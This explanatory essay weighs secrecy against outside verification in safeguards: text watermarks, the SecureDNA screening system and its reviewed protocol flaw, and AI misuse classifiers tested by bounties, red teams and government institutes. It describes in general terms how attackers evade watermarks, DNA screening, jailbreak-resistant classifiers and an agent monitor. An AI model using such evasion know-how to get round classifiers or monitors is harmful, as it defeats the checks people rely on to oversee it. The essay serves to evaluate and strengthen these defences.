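Digital signatures let everyone check a mark that only one party can make. The signer uses a private key, and everyone else checks the result with a matching public key, which doesn't help them sign anything. Anthropic and OpenAI use digital signatures in Content Credentials, signed notes that they attach to image files under an open standard called C2PA. Forging a note should require the private key. But the note is stored separately from the picture itself, so a screenshot removes it, and text copied into an email has no file to carry it.

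Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues have tried to hide a signature in the words of a text. Signatures are much more fragile than a count of favoured words, because changing one bit makes the check fail. According to Milis and colleagues, the version published in 2025 needs an unbroken stretch of the text to survive. If the signature took up 300 words and an editor changed 1% of the words at random, all 300 would survive only about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>). A longer document can repeat the signature, but a thorough paraphrase would destroy every copy. In a second paper, Fairoze and other colleagues found that a watermark could in principle be robust, unforgeable and publicly checkable at once, but that building one is impractical with current embedding methods.

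This fragility does help against piggybacking, because an attacker who changes a word inside the signed stretch breaks the signature. The designer has to choose how much editing the mark should survive, and can't easily allow an honest correction while blocking a dishonest one of the same size. Aiwei Liu and colleagues (2024) instead train one neural network to embed the mark and another to detect it, and publish only the detector. Their mark tolerates more editing than a signature, but its security depends on the difficulty of working backwards from the published network and has no cryptographic proof.

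Zero-knowledge detection keeps the ordinary secret key but lets others check the provider's answer. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. André Adelsbach and Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi applied the idea to watermarks in 2001. For the 200-word text, the provider would first publish a commitment to its key, which hides the key but prevents the provider from switching to another one later. When someone submits the text, the provider proves that the committed key gives a $z$ above the threshold. The person who submitted it learns that the verdict is correct, but not which words were favoured or even the exact score.

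This would help someone who suspects a provider of denying its own model's output. People still couldn't check texts entirely on their own, because the provider has to produce a new proof for each query, which takes more computing than running the detector alone. The provider would also still have to limit queries, because someone trying to remove a watermark can learn from a "yes" that they need to keep rewriting, whether or not the answer comes with a proof.

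## Is a list of hazards a key? Evidence from DNA synthesis screening

With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner of a watermark can show that a verdict is right without showing the key. Companies that make DNA to order need a similar way to check whether an order is dangerous, because the customer may regard the sequence as a trade secret and the people who keep the list of dangerous sequences may not want to reveal it. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureDNA, a free screening system from a Swiss foundation of the same name, which compares the order with the list without revealing either to the other side. The designers, who include the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, published the protocol and the software that DNA companies run but keep the reference list secret.

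SecureDNA's list can hold two kinds of secret, only one of which can be replaced after a leak. SecureDNA chooses at random which parts of a hazard to guard most heavily and which altered versions of those parts to include. If somebody learns these choices, the staff can make new ones, as they would replace a key. The list could also include a newly found hazard that few people know about, and new choices would not make that hazard secret again once somebody had learned what it is.

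### Guarding a sequence with random variants

Most screening programs look for resemblance, so they often have to decide whether a short stretch of DNA looks more like a dangerous gene or a harmless one, and human experts review the doubtful cases. SecureDNA looks only for exact matches. Its software cuts each controlled sequence into overlapping windows, which are 30 or 42 bases (letters of DNA) long, or 20 amino acids long for proteins. Let $C$ be the set of these windows, $V$ a set of altered windows that would probably still work, and $H$ the windows that also occur in harmless sequences. The list is then

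$$(C \cup V) \setminus H,$$

which means everything in $C$ or $V$ that isn't in $H$. Leaving out $H$ prevents false alarms on known harmless sequences, so the system can run without human reviewers.

Changing one letter of a listed sequence is enough to avoid an exact match with it. The variants in $V$ catch many such changes, but no list can hold every version that might work. Gretton, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore make the gaps unpredictable by including variants at random, in a preprint first titled *Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening* and later renamed *Exact-match search with functional variant prediction enables automated DNA screening*. According to the MIT Media Lab, evaders can't know how many changes will get them past the list, so they have to make a lot of them, and each change makes the result less likely to work.

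For example, a hypothetical spam filter might list the word "cheap" and a random selection of its misspellings, including most of those with one wrong letter and a smaller share of those with two or more.

| Wrong letters | Filter misses the word | Reader still understands it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 99% | 5% | 5% |

Without seeing the list, the spammer does best with two wrong letters, which work 30% of the time. If the message needs four such words and the provider draws a separate selection for each, all four work about 0.8% of the time (0.3<sup>4</sup>). A spammer who has seen the list can pick unlisted misspellings with one wrong letter, which each work 95% of the time, so all four work about 81% of the time (0.95<sup>4</sup>). The provider can reverse most of that increase by drawing new selections.

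A random selection like this meets one of Carlini and colleagues' two conditions for a legitimate secret, because it is easy to replace. It does worse on the other, which is that querying the system shouldn't reveal the secret, because every answer from the filter reveals whether one version is on the list. SecureDNA therefore has to limit how many queries people can make, and redraw the selection before the answers reveal much of it.

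### The test on a harmless virus

Gretton and colleagues tested the method on M13, a virus that infects bacteria and is harmless to people. They protected nine of its windows and invited a "red team", a group that plays the attacker, to get past them. The red team launched up to 21,000 attacks on each window and measured how well the altered viruses functioned. According to an earlier abstract among SecureDNA's *Manuscripts*, the attacks changed up to six amino acids.

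This experiment had an advantage over Microsoft's Paraphrase Project because it measured function, while the Microsoft project relied on computer predictions. Gretton and colleagues used what they learned to find windows in regulated pathogens that would be easy to defend, and built a test list from them. They say the M13 results indicate that this list would block 99.999% of functional attacks.

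The experiment was large, but it tested too few attacks to establish that figure on its own. It covered nine windows with up to 21,000 attacks each, or at most 189,000 in total. Even if all of those variants had worked and the list had caught every one, the usual 95% confidence limit would still allow a failure rate of about 1 in 63,000. The claim also depends on the M13 results applying to quite different viruses, which may tolerate changes in other places. Gretton and colleagues looked for windows with features that had predicted a good defence in M13. This is sensible, but it assumes that the same features matter in other viruses.

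The red team also stayed fairly close to the natural sequence. AI design tools can move much further from it, as the Paraphrase Project showed, and a list of predicted variants can't cover designs that nobody predicted. Baum and colleagues expect these tools to undermine screening gradually, and suggest that the tools' operators log controlled designs so that screeners can add them to the list.

### Comparing an order with a list that nobody may see

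SecureDNA could send its list to every DNA company, or the companies could send every order to SecureDNA, but either would expose one side's secret. One way to avoid this is to compare hashes. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking output that nobody can reverse. The company hashes the windows in an order, SecureDNA hashes the windows on its list, and if two hashes match, the windows match.

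Plain hashing fails because the windows are short. A thief who can't reverse a hash can still hash every possible window and look for the results on the list. With four possible letters at each base, a 30-base window has 4<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.15 × 10<sup>18</sup>, possibilities. At an assumed trillion hashes a second, trying them all would take about 13 days. Trying every 42-base window would take more than 600,000 years, but the thief could start with sequences that exist in nature. By SecureDNA's count, a public database of viral sequences held fewer than a billion different 42-base windows in May 2019, which the thief could hash in under a thousandth of a second.

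Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from doing this. But the company and the database would both need the key to compute matching hashes. The company could then search the list by guessing, and the database could do the same with customers' orders. SecureDNA gives the key to neither and keeps it on a separate keyserver, which applies it on request.

The keyserver shouldn't see the orders either, so the company "blinds" each window before sending it. Let $M(s)$ be the number that the hash function assigns to window $s$, and let $k$ be the key. The company raises $M(s)$ to a random power $r$ and sends the result. The keyserver raises that to the power $k$ and sends it back, and the company then undoes $r$:

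$$\left(\left(M(s)^{r}\right)^{k}\right)^{1/r} = M(s)^{k}.$$

For example, suppose that all calculations use remainders after division by 23, the window's hash is 3, and the key is 4. The company picks $r = 5$, calculates 3<sup>5</sup> = 243, and sends the remainder, 13. The keyserver raises 13 to the fourth power, which leaves 18, and returns that. Here, raising a number to the ninth power undoes raising it to the fifth, so the company computes 18<sup>9</sup> and gets 12. This is the keyed hash, since 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 also leaves 12. The keyserver receives only the 13, which another window could have produced with a different $r$.

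The company sends 12 to the database, which holds the keyed hashes of everything on the list and reports whether 12 is among them. The database doesn't have the key, so it can't work out the list from its own records.

### Splitting the key

A single keyserver would attract attackers, and DNA companies everywhere would have to stop work if it failed. SecureDNA divides the key among five servers using a method Shamir published in 1979. Any three servers can do the keyserver's job together, but the shares held by any two reveal nothing about the key. The method works because three points determine a parabola but two don't.

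Exponents in the small example behave like remainders after division by 11. The parabola $y = 4 + x + x^2$ crosses the vertical axis at 4, which is the key. The five servers receive the remainders of its values at $x = 1$ to $5$, which are 6, 10, 5, 2 and 1. Anyone with the first three shares could calculate 3 × 6 − 3 × 10 + 5 = −7, which has remainder 4 after division by 11.

The servers don't do that sum, because it would put the whole key in one place. Each of them instead raises the company's blinded number, 13, to its own share times its own multiplier (3, −3 or 1). The company gets back 9, 12 and 4 and multiplies them. The product is 432, which leaves 18 after division by 23, the same answer that a single keyserver gave. In general, if $X$ is the blinded number, $k_i$ a server's share and $\lambda_i$ its multiplier,

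$$\prod_i X^{\lambda_i k_i} = X^{k}.$$

The operators change the key every one to two weeks and could recompute the whole list in three days. A thief who wants the key therefore has to break into three servers between one change and the next.

None of this stops a customer from asking about one window after another, so the servers also limit the rate of queries. According to Baum and colleagues, the present hardware can screen more than 4 trillion bases a year. At roughly one window per base, an attacker who took over all of it would need almost 290,000 years to try every 30-base window. Searching only known sequences would take far fewer queries, so each company needs its own limit in addition to one on the whole system.

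### The trial on 67 million bases

Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on past orders from companies in the United States, Europe and China. The orders contained more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces, totaling over 67 million bases. About 6 million of these bases came from experiments that use DNA to store data.

The system found no match in 96% of the sequences. It flagged 0.57% for the company's attention and recommended refusing another 0.27%. Most of the recommended refusals were for sequences unique to controlled or potentially pandemic viruses. Thirty, or one in 5,000 sequences screened, were false alarms. These all came from relatives of controlled viruses, and involved strains or laboratory mutants that were not in GenBank, the main public sequence database.

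Baum and colleagues stress that there were no false alarms among sequences in GenBank, but this result is less impressive given that the software checks the list against GenBank and removes anything that also occurs in harmless sequences. The 30 false alarms are more informative because they involve sequences that the software could not check beforehand. Their number depends on what counts as a false alarm. A preprint with the same title, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), reported no random false alarms on a data set of the same size, on the grounds that every refused gene was closely related to a hazard.

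At current volumes, the newer figures would mean about four wrong refusals a day worldwide. Baum and colleagues expect about 50 other requests a day from laboratories with good reasons to order controlled DNA. These laboratories can attach an "exemption token", a digital certificate in which their biosafety officer lists the sequences they may order. The system also seems fast and cheap enough to use widely. It screens a typical order faster than most web pages load, and a $50 computer can do the company's share of the work for a benchtop DNA machine.

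The system missed none of the controlled sequences in the trial. But the orders came from ordinary customers, who had no reason to disguise anything, so the trial mostly measures how often SecureDNA would hinder honest research. The evidence about evaders comes from M13.

### What outsiders found in the code

The designers had published their code, so a group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, could examine it without joining the project. Their paper, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), covers version 1.0.8, about 64,000 lines of code. The group had to reconstruct the protocols partly from the code because the written descriptions left out too much. They used a program that works through every essentially different way a protocol can run while an attacker controls the network.

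The flaw was in the messages that a DNA company and a server use to identify themselves to each other. Exploiting it did not require breaking the cryptography. The designers wanted each side to verify the other's identity, but only the company could be sure whom it was talking to.

An attacker who has taken over a keyserver can impersonate an honest company that connects to it. The corrupt server opens its own connection to an honest server, receives a challenge, and passes it on to the company. The company signs the challenge, as it would for any keyserver, and the corrupt server submits the signature as its own. The honest server then counts the attacker's queries against the company's allowance. By repeating this with other companies, the attacker could make far more queries about the list than the limits should permit. Sherman and colleagues built a working demonstration of this attack.

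The company's signature didn't cover the identity of the server it was meant for. A well-known protocol from 1978 had a similar flaw, which went unnoticed for 17 years until an analyst found it using software. Sherman and colleagues proposed that both sides sign a message containing both of their identities and the session identifier, and proved in their model that this solves the problem. SecureDNA made the change, about five lines of code, in version 1.1.0.

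Sherman and colleagues rate the risk from the original flaw as low. An attacker must first corrupt a server or trick companies into trusting a false one, and someone who controls a server could do simpler kinds of damage, such as giving wrong answers. Still, the flaw illustrates the scrutiny argument for publishing a design. Some of the world's best cryptographers had worked on the system and had proofs for its mathematical core, yet outsiders found a mistake in the part around it without needing to see the list, and the owner could repair it. Such reviewers are scarce, though. The Institute for Progress' *How to secure the DNA supply chain* counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

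The reviewers also noticed differences between the design and the system in use. Under the design, no machine ever holds the complete key, but the operators generated it in one place and then split it. They said a future update would change this. The design also calls for the servers to refresh their shares of the key regularly, but the operators had not yet built that feature and replaced the whole key instead.

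The rate limits also depended on more than the public code. In version 1.0.8, each DNA company wrote its own limit into its certificate and could set it very high. When Sherman and colleagues pointed this out, the SecureDNA team replied that their main defence was monitoring. Software and staff look for unusual behaviour, and the team can revoke the certificates of anyone who misuses the system. A newer version also checks for high limits, and the servers enforce their own limits.

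The team had not published the monitoring software, and their paper did not mention the monitoring strategy. The software's exact triggers are worth hiding for the same reason as a bank's fraud limits. But a general description of the strategy would have given away little, and reviewers could have learned from it which attacks the operators expected monitoring to catch. Sherman and colleagues accept that monitoring helps, but don't want SecureDNA to rely on it so heavily, because it is expensive to keep up for years and staff may become less careful.

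### How much does it matter if the list leaks?

The argument over rate limits led to a disagreement about how much the list's secrecy matters. Rate limits exist mainly to protect the list, and in an early paper the project team wanted its secrecy "protected at the highest possible level while preserving usability". When Sherman and colleagues showed them how an attacker could get round the limits, the team answered that secrecy was not very important, because public documents already describe most known hazards. They said it mattered mainly for the few new discoveries not yet widely known.

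Sherman and colleagues still consider the secrecy important, and add that much simpler designs would be possible without this goal. If the list were public, every DNA company could download it and check orders on its own computers. Orders would never leave the company, so nobody would need keyservers to protect customers' privacy.

The two sides are partly talking about different contents of the list. The table separates them from the other parts of the system.

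| Part of SecureDNA | Who knows it | What a leak would do |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and company software | Everyone | Nothing, since they are public |
| Key | Nobody, if the operators follow the design | Let a thief with the hashed list test guesses about its contents |
| Choice of windows and variants | The people who build the list | Help evaders until the next draw |
| Well-known hazards | Anyone who reads the official control lists | Very little |
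| A newly found hazard | Its discoverer and a curator | Lasting harm |

The team is right about well-known hazards. When SecureDNA itself refuses an order, it shows the customer which part matched, which pathogen that part came from and why the pathogen is dangerous. Sherman and colleagues worried about these explanations, but the team said that customers and companies demand them and that it would treat new hazards differently.

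Which variants are chosen is worth hiding even when everyone knows the hazard. A leak would let evaders escape detection with fewer changes, as in the spam example, which makes the result more likely to work. For that reason, Baum and colleagues call this secrecy a critical feature. But it only has to last until the staff draw new variants, so an occasional leak does limited damage.

The key helps least with new hazards, where a leak matters most. Replacing the key protects the list only from people who have not yet seen it. A thief who obtained the hashed list and its key could keep testing guesses against that copy for years, whatever the operators did afterwards. Sherman and colleagues also point out that the encryption would not withstand a quantum computer, and they doubted that any replacement would be fast enough. This is a bigger worry for a virus that may be dangerous for decades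 than for variants that will be out of date in a month.

Refusing an order reveals information about a list of hazards, even if the list itself is kept secret. A customer who is refused an obscure sequence learns that an expert considers it dangerous, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Giving no explanation makes the refusal less informative, but a system that screens for a secret hazard can't avoid this disclosure entirely, because it has to refuse the order.

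So far this use of the list seems to be mostly a plan. The 2024 preprint states an ambition, not the practice at the time, when it says that "By design, no one" knows the list in plain form. It also says that SecureDNA's staff watch for newly reported threats and add them to the list, and that a future arrangement might restrict knowledge of an unpublished hazard to its discoverer and one approved curator. Every hazard on the list was public at the time. The 2026 paper still treats this use as a future possibility, suggesting that countries could screen for emerging threats without publicly acknowledging them.

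If secret screening worked, the researchers who withheld the botulinum sequence in 2013 could have asked DNA companies to refuse it without telling them what it was. But this would not have corrected their mistake about the toxin. The mistake could even have lasted longer, and companies would have refused orders over an exaggerated danger. Other experts would still need some form of tiered access to check whether a secret entry belongs on the list.

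### Screening with open data

IBBIS, the nonprofit that controls access to the Paraphrase Project's withheld data, also offers a free screening tool, the Common Mechanism, whose code and reference data are public. The tool compares DNA orders with the reference data. A company can run it on its own computers, and anyone who disputes a result can repeat the comparison and check the data for errors.

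An evader can also download the program and test disguised orders in private, with no rate limit or monitoring team to get past. The operators can make the program better at recognising disguises, but they can't hide which ones it misses. Open reference data also can't include a hazard that its discoverer wants to keep secret.

Comparison by similarity also produces many false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) describes a test of BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences. On average, 34% of the program's results wrongly indicated a similarity to something of concern. Further checks can reduce these errors, and human reviewers can sort out the rest, but their time costs money. According to the forum post *More Than Just A, T, C, and G*, no DNA company had adopted the Common Mechanism as of winter 2024, though a few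 were testing it. The post attributes this to the added cost in a low-margin business and the lack of regulation requiring such screening.

Many companies have instead built their own screening programs and kept the details private. Diggans and Leproust (2019) note in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* that this makes it hard to tell when a program is "good enough", although the International Gene Synthesis Consortium gives prospective members a set of test sequences. Unlike SecureDNA, such a program has a design hidden from reviewers, and it may lack a random element that the company can redraw after a leak.

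A company could also check orders against open data for well-known hazards, where secrecy gains little, and query a secret hashed list for new hazards and random variants. Outsiders could then correct most of the reference data, and the secret part would be small enough for a few vetted experts to review properly.

### What the law requires

Any screening method protects only against people who order from companies that use it. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members of the consortium, who screen voluntarily, handle about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. According to Asimov Press, a US advisory board recommended in 2006 that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen, and the government took 18 years to act. Its 2024 framework told these researchers to choose companies that publicly state that they follow the government's screening rules, but it did not require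 companies to screen orders from other customers. In May 2025 a presidential order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

Sherman and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no law or standard required screening. That month, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

A legal duty to screen would make secret lists a problem, because companies would have to refuse orders on the basis of entries they can't read. SecureDNA partly addresses this by having its database send the company a signed and dated receipt after each check, identifying the version of the list used. The company could show the receipt to a regulator without either of them seeing the list, but the receipt doesn't show whether the list was complete.

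## Can outsiders check a safeguard whose details are withheld?

A regulator who sees only SecureDNA's receipts can't judge whether the list is good. AI developers have a similar problem with their misuse classifiers, the programs that read a conversation and stop the model if it is about to help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. A document explaining exactly what a classifier blocks would help evaders and might be an information hazard. If the developer publishes nothing, the public has only the developer's word that the classifier works. The large developers publish quite a lot, and outsiders can check a surprising amount of it.

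### What Anthropic has published

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-English list of forbidden and permitted categories. Acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden, for example, while explaining high-school chemistry is permitted. A language model writes example conversations for each category, other programs translate and rephrase them, and the developers train two classifiers on the results. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

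Sharma and colleagues include the training formula and a full constitution on chemical weapons in their paper. In a footnote, they say they omit certain details "to preserve system security".

The successor is cheaper to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start with a probe, which is a weighted sum much like the spam filter's. Its inputs are the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each word. If $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at word $t$, the probe's score is

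$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b,$$

averaged over neighbouring words so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless conversation. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has to compute the activations anyway. When the score is high enough, which happened in about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

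If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65. People outside Anthropic can calculate this score but can't tell whether it would stop the conversation, because the paper doesn't give the threshold.

| Part | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The two stages and the formula that combines them | The trained weights, and the exact size of some models |
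| Training | How the developers generate examples, and what the training optimises | The examples themselves |
| Topics | The 2025 constitution on chemical weapons | The constitution behind the 2026 system |
| Thresholds | For most experiments, the share of harmless chats that the setting would refuse | The numbers |
| Performance | Refusal rates, hours of testing, attempts and successes | Nothing obvious, though nobody knows how much real misuse gets through |
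| Test questions | How many there were, and how the graders worked | Most of the questions, and the reference answers |

The withheld parts are worth protecting, but they aren't keys. Anthropic can change a threshold in minutes, but the list of dangerous topics depends on chemistry and biology, so Anthropic can't redraw it at random.

OpenAI has disclosed a similar outline of its system. Its system card for GPT-5, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, describes the first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is related to biology. A check that takes more compute follows only when necessary. OpenAI's first tier therefore screens for a subject, whereas Anthropic's first stage screens for attempts to get round the model's safeguards. A biologist can infer that OpenAI's system will examine many of their ordinary questions more closely, but not which ones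 it will refuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Google researchers, covers the same approach and discusses probes as a first line of defence that takes little compute, used before a language-model classifier.

### What readers can work out from the figures

In a 2024 trial, outsiders spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get a prototype to give detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it commercially unusable. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but Anthropic had tested it with automated attacks instead of thousands of hours of human effort. Sharma and colleagues report all of this, so a careful reader can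 see that the long human test and the low refusal rate belong to different systems.

The headline refusal rate for the 2026 system is 0.05%, which its developers compare with the earlier 0.38%. The same paper has a closer comparison. When Anthropic rebuilt the older design for these experiments, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the improvement on that measure is from 73 refusals per 100,000 queries to 50. Two intermediate designs refused slightly fewer than 40. (They cost far more to run, which is a good reason not to prefer them.)

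Outsiders can also check how strong the evidence of greater robustness is. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the 2026 system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half of an unprotected model's detail. Testers of the rebuilt older design had found 13 in 695,000 attempts, or 0.0187 per thousand. If the new system were no better, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and the chance of seeing one or none would be

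$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12.$$

A result this good would therefore happen by luck about one time in eight even if the new system were no better. That estimate holds only if the attempts were independent, and one person's thousand attempts usually aren't. The new system probably is better, but the test was too small to confirm it. Outsiders can calculate this only because Cunningham and colleagues published the counts as well as the rates, and the counts don't help attackers.

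The quality of the questions is harder to judge. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the marking scheme rather than the classifiers, and that many answers were less useful than their scores implied. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens without seeing the questions and the marking scheme.

### Public questions and private ones

Developers also test what their models know before any classifier intervenes, and the people who write these tests have to decide whether to publish the questions. In 2024, Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues published WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge and removed those they considered too sensitive. A model that does well on WMDP probably has some dangerous knowledge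 too, but the test doesn't measure that directly.

The WMDP benchmark is public, so anyone can run it, look up the answers and object to a bad question. But published questions may end up in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. A developer could also train a model to fail these particular questions while leaving more dangerous knowledge intact.

The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and its partners, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Its makers share the questions with developers but don't publish them. They have published a description of the test and the scores of human experts, who averaged about 22% on questions in their own fields. Outsiders can therefore compare models with each other and with virologists, but they have to trust that the questions are sound.

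Developers disclose less about many other tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Readers can interpret those results because benchmarks usually come with some example questions. Epoch AI found too little information about the remaining evaluations to determine what a given score meant.

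Outsiders recently tried to check one such finding using public evidence. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that this is probably right, but finds the evidence thin. Much of it is the opinion of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, human participants had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool time and a million tokens. The reviewers estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times more resources, so the test may understate what the model can do.

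The reviewers didn't need any hazardous answers to make this criticism, because Anthropic had published the test's conditions. But they could not judge whether the experts' opinions were reasonable. They recommend giving an outside assessor all the nonpublic evidence and letting the assessor publish a conclusion.

In many test items, a good answer would be hazardous but the question itself is not. Sharma and colleagues gave their testers ten questions of this kind. A developer could publish such questions after replacing them, and keep the answers private.

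### What a bug bounty can show

Anthropic recruited testers in 2024 through a bounty programme run with HackerOne. About 800 people applied, 405 were invited, and an estimated 183 actively took part. Anthropic told them how the system was built, offered up to $15,000 for a report, and paid out $95,000 in total. For the later systems, it raised the maximum to $35,000, supplied sample questions with their marking schemes, and paid more for attacks that worked on many questions. These testers were informed attackers in most respects, but they did not have the weights or the thresholds.

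A bounty tests the working system, including parts that never appear in a paper, so it can expose errors that outsiders could not find by reading about the training method. One report from the 2024 programme seemed to show a complete bypass of the classifiers. Anthropic found that the classifier had worked correctly, but an error in the surrounding software had delayed the cut-off.

A bounty can show only that its participants didn't break the system for the money offered. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that no bounty participant found a single attack that got near-complete answers to every question from their two-stage system, the immediate predecessor of the final design. Expert testers outside the bounty did find such attacks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anyone who had seen only the bounty results would have overestimated the system's security.

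The company also chooses the participants, the questions and the standard of success. People it doesn't invite may lose their accounts if they test the classifier on their own, because their questions look like misuse. Speakers at a 2024 workshop therefore called for "safe harbors", legal and technical protections for outside evaluators (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024). Software researchers already have more of these protections than AI researchers do.

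### Testers who see behind the redactions

Governments can send testers who are harder for a company to refuse and who may know things about weapons that the company doesn't. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the American and British government institutes for AI security tested several versions of its safeguards. Their findings led to changes. The nonprofit FAR.AI has also attacked versions of the classifiers. Outsiders learn from such accounts that competent people tested the safeguards and that the company fixed some problems, but they rarely learn how many remained.

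Some outside reviewers publish their own opinions after reading material that the public can't see. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about AI systems that automate research. The same procedure would suit a report on weapons. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tries to indicate wherever its conclusions depend on nonpublic evidence, so readers know which ones to take on trust. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update.

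Without such a reader, the public may learn little about what was redacted. In the published table of contents of the same Risk Report, Anthropic lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so the public doesn't even know its subject.

Reviewers must keep secrets too, or companies won't trust them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, and limits who knows what. These precautions make leaks less likely, but they also limit how many people can check the reviewer's work.

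Outsiders with inside access can find flaws. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. That system looks for misbehaving agents rather than people who want weapons. Still, three weeks of work by two people is a small effort for a large company, and OpenAI didn't have to publish the monitor to benefit from the test.

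### The months when the classifiers were off

All the evidence so far concerns how well a classifier works when it runs. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there was no record that could have alerted anyone.

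Anthropic later used one of its own models to search the conversations, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company thinks the gap very probably didn't increase real-world risk. But it raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said other problems of this kind were now more likely to exist.

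Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025, in the middle of these eleven months. The figure may be accurate for the traffic they measured, but readers couldn't have learned from it that other traffic bypassed the classifiers. A bounty hunter using the normal route wouldn't have noticed the bypass either.

An auditor could check that a classifier runs on every route by which people can reach the model without learning its forbidden topics or thresholds. Antivirus companies have long agreed to treat a particular harmless file as a virus, so that customers can test whether their protection is on. An AI developer could similarly set its classifier to flag a harmless phrase. The auditor would list every route to the model, send the phrase through each one, and check that the log recorded it.

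The August report also omits one incident entirely. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal documents, and published the review. According to the model's review, the incident was among the most informative about alignment, and Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. The company deserves some credit for publishing them, but a review by its own model is no substitute for an independent one. When the report appeared, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside audit of these reports.

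### What the law lets developers remove

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for new frontier models, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

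The law doesn't require companies to routinely show anyone their unredacted frameworks. California's emergency services office receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and the attorney general can investigate violations. Ordinarily, though, the public sees a redacted framework that no official has compared with the original.

The grounds for redaction also mix security with commercial interest. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which predates SB 53, lists three kinds of material that appear only in the internal version: proprietary information, information that could help threat actors, and preliminary analyses that the company was still refining. Proprietary information would fit under SB 53's protection of trade secrets, while information that could help threat actors is the central concern in this debate.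 Preliminary analyses have no obvious place among the law's grounds, and they may be what an independent expert would most like to see.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models more clearly separates what the public sees from what the regulator sees. Developers who sign the code publish summaries of their safety framework and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The European Commission's AI Office receives the unredacted framework and the full model report. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories also commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found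 no suitable evaluator.

This division is sensible in principle for a misuse classifier, but it works only if the AI Office has staff who can critically assess the classifier's test results, because nobody else will see the whole document.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. Their value will depend on whether auditors can see the redacted passages, test the running system instead of only reading about it, and tell the public about any disagreement. An audit of paperwork alone would probably have missed the contractor platforms, because Anthropic's February report didn't address them as a source of risk.

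### Evaluators with a desk in the building

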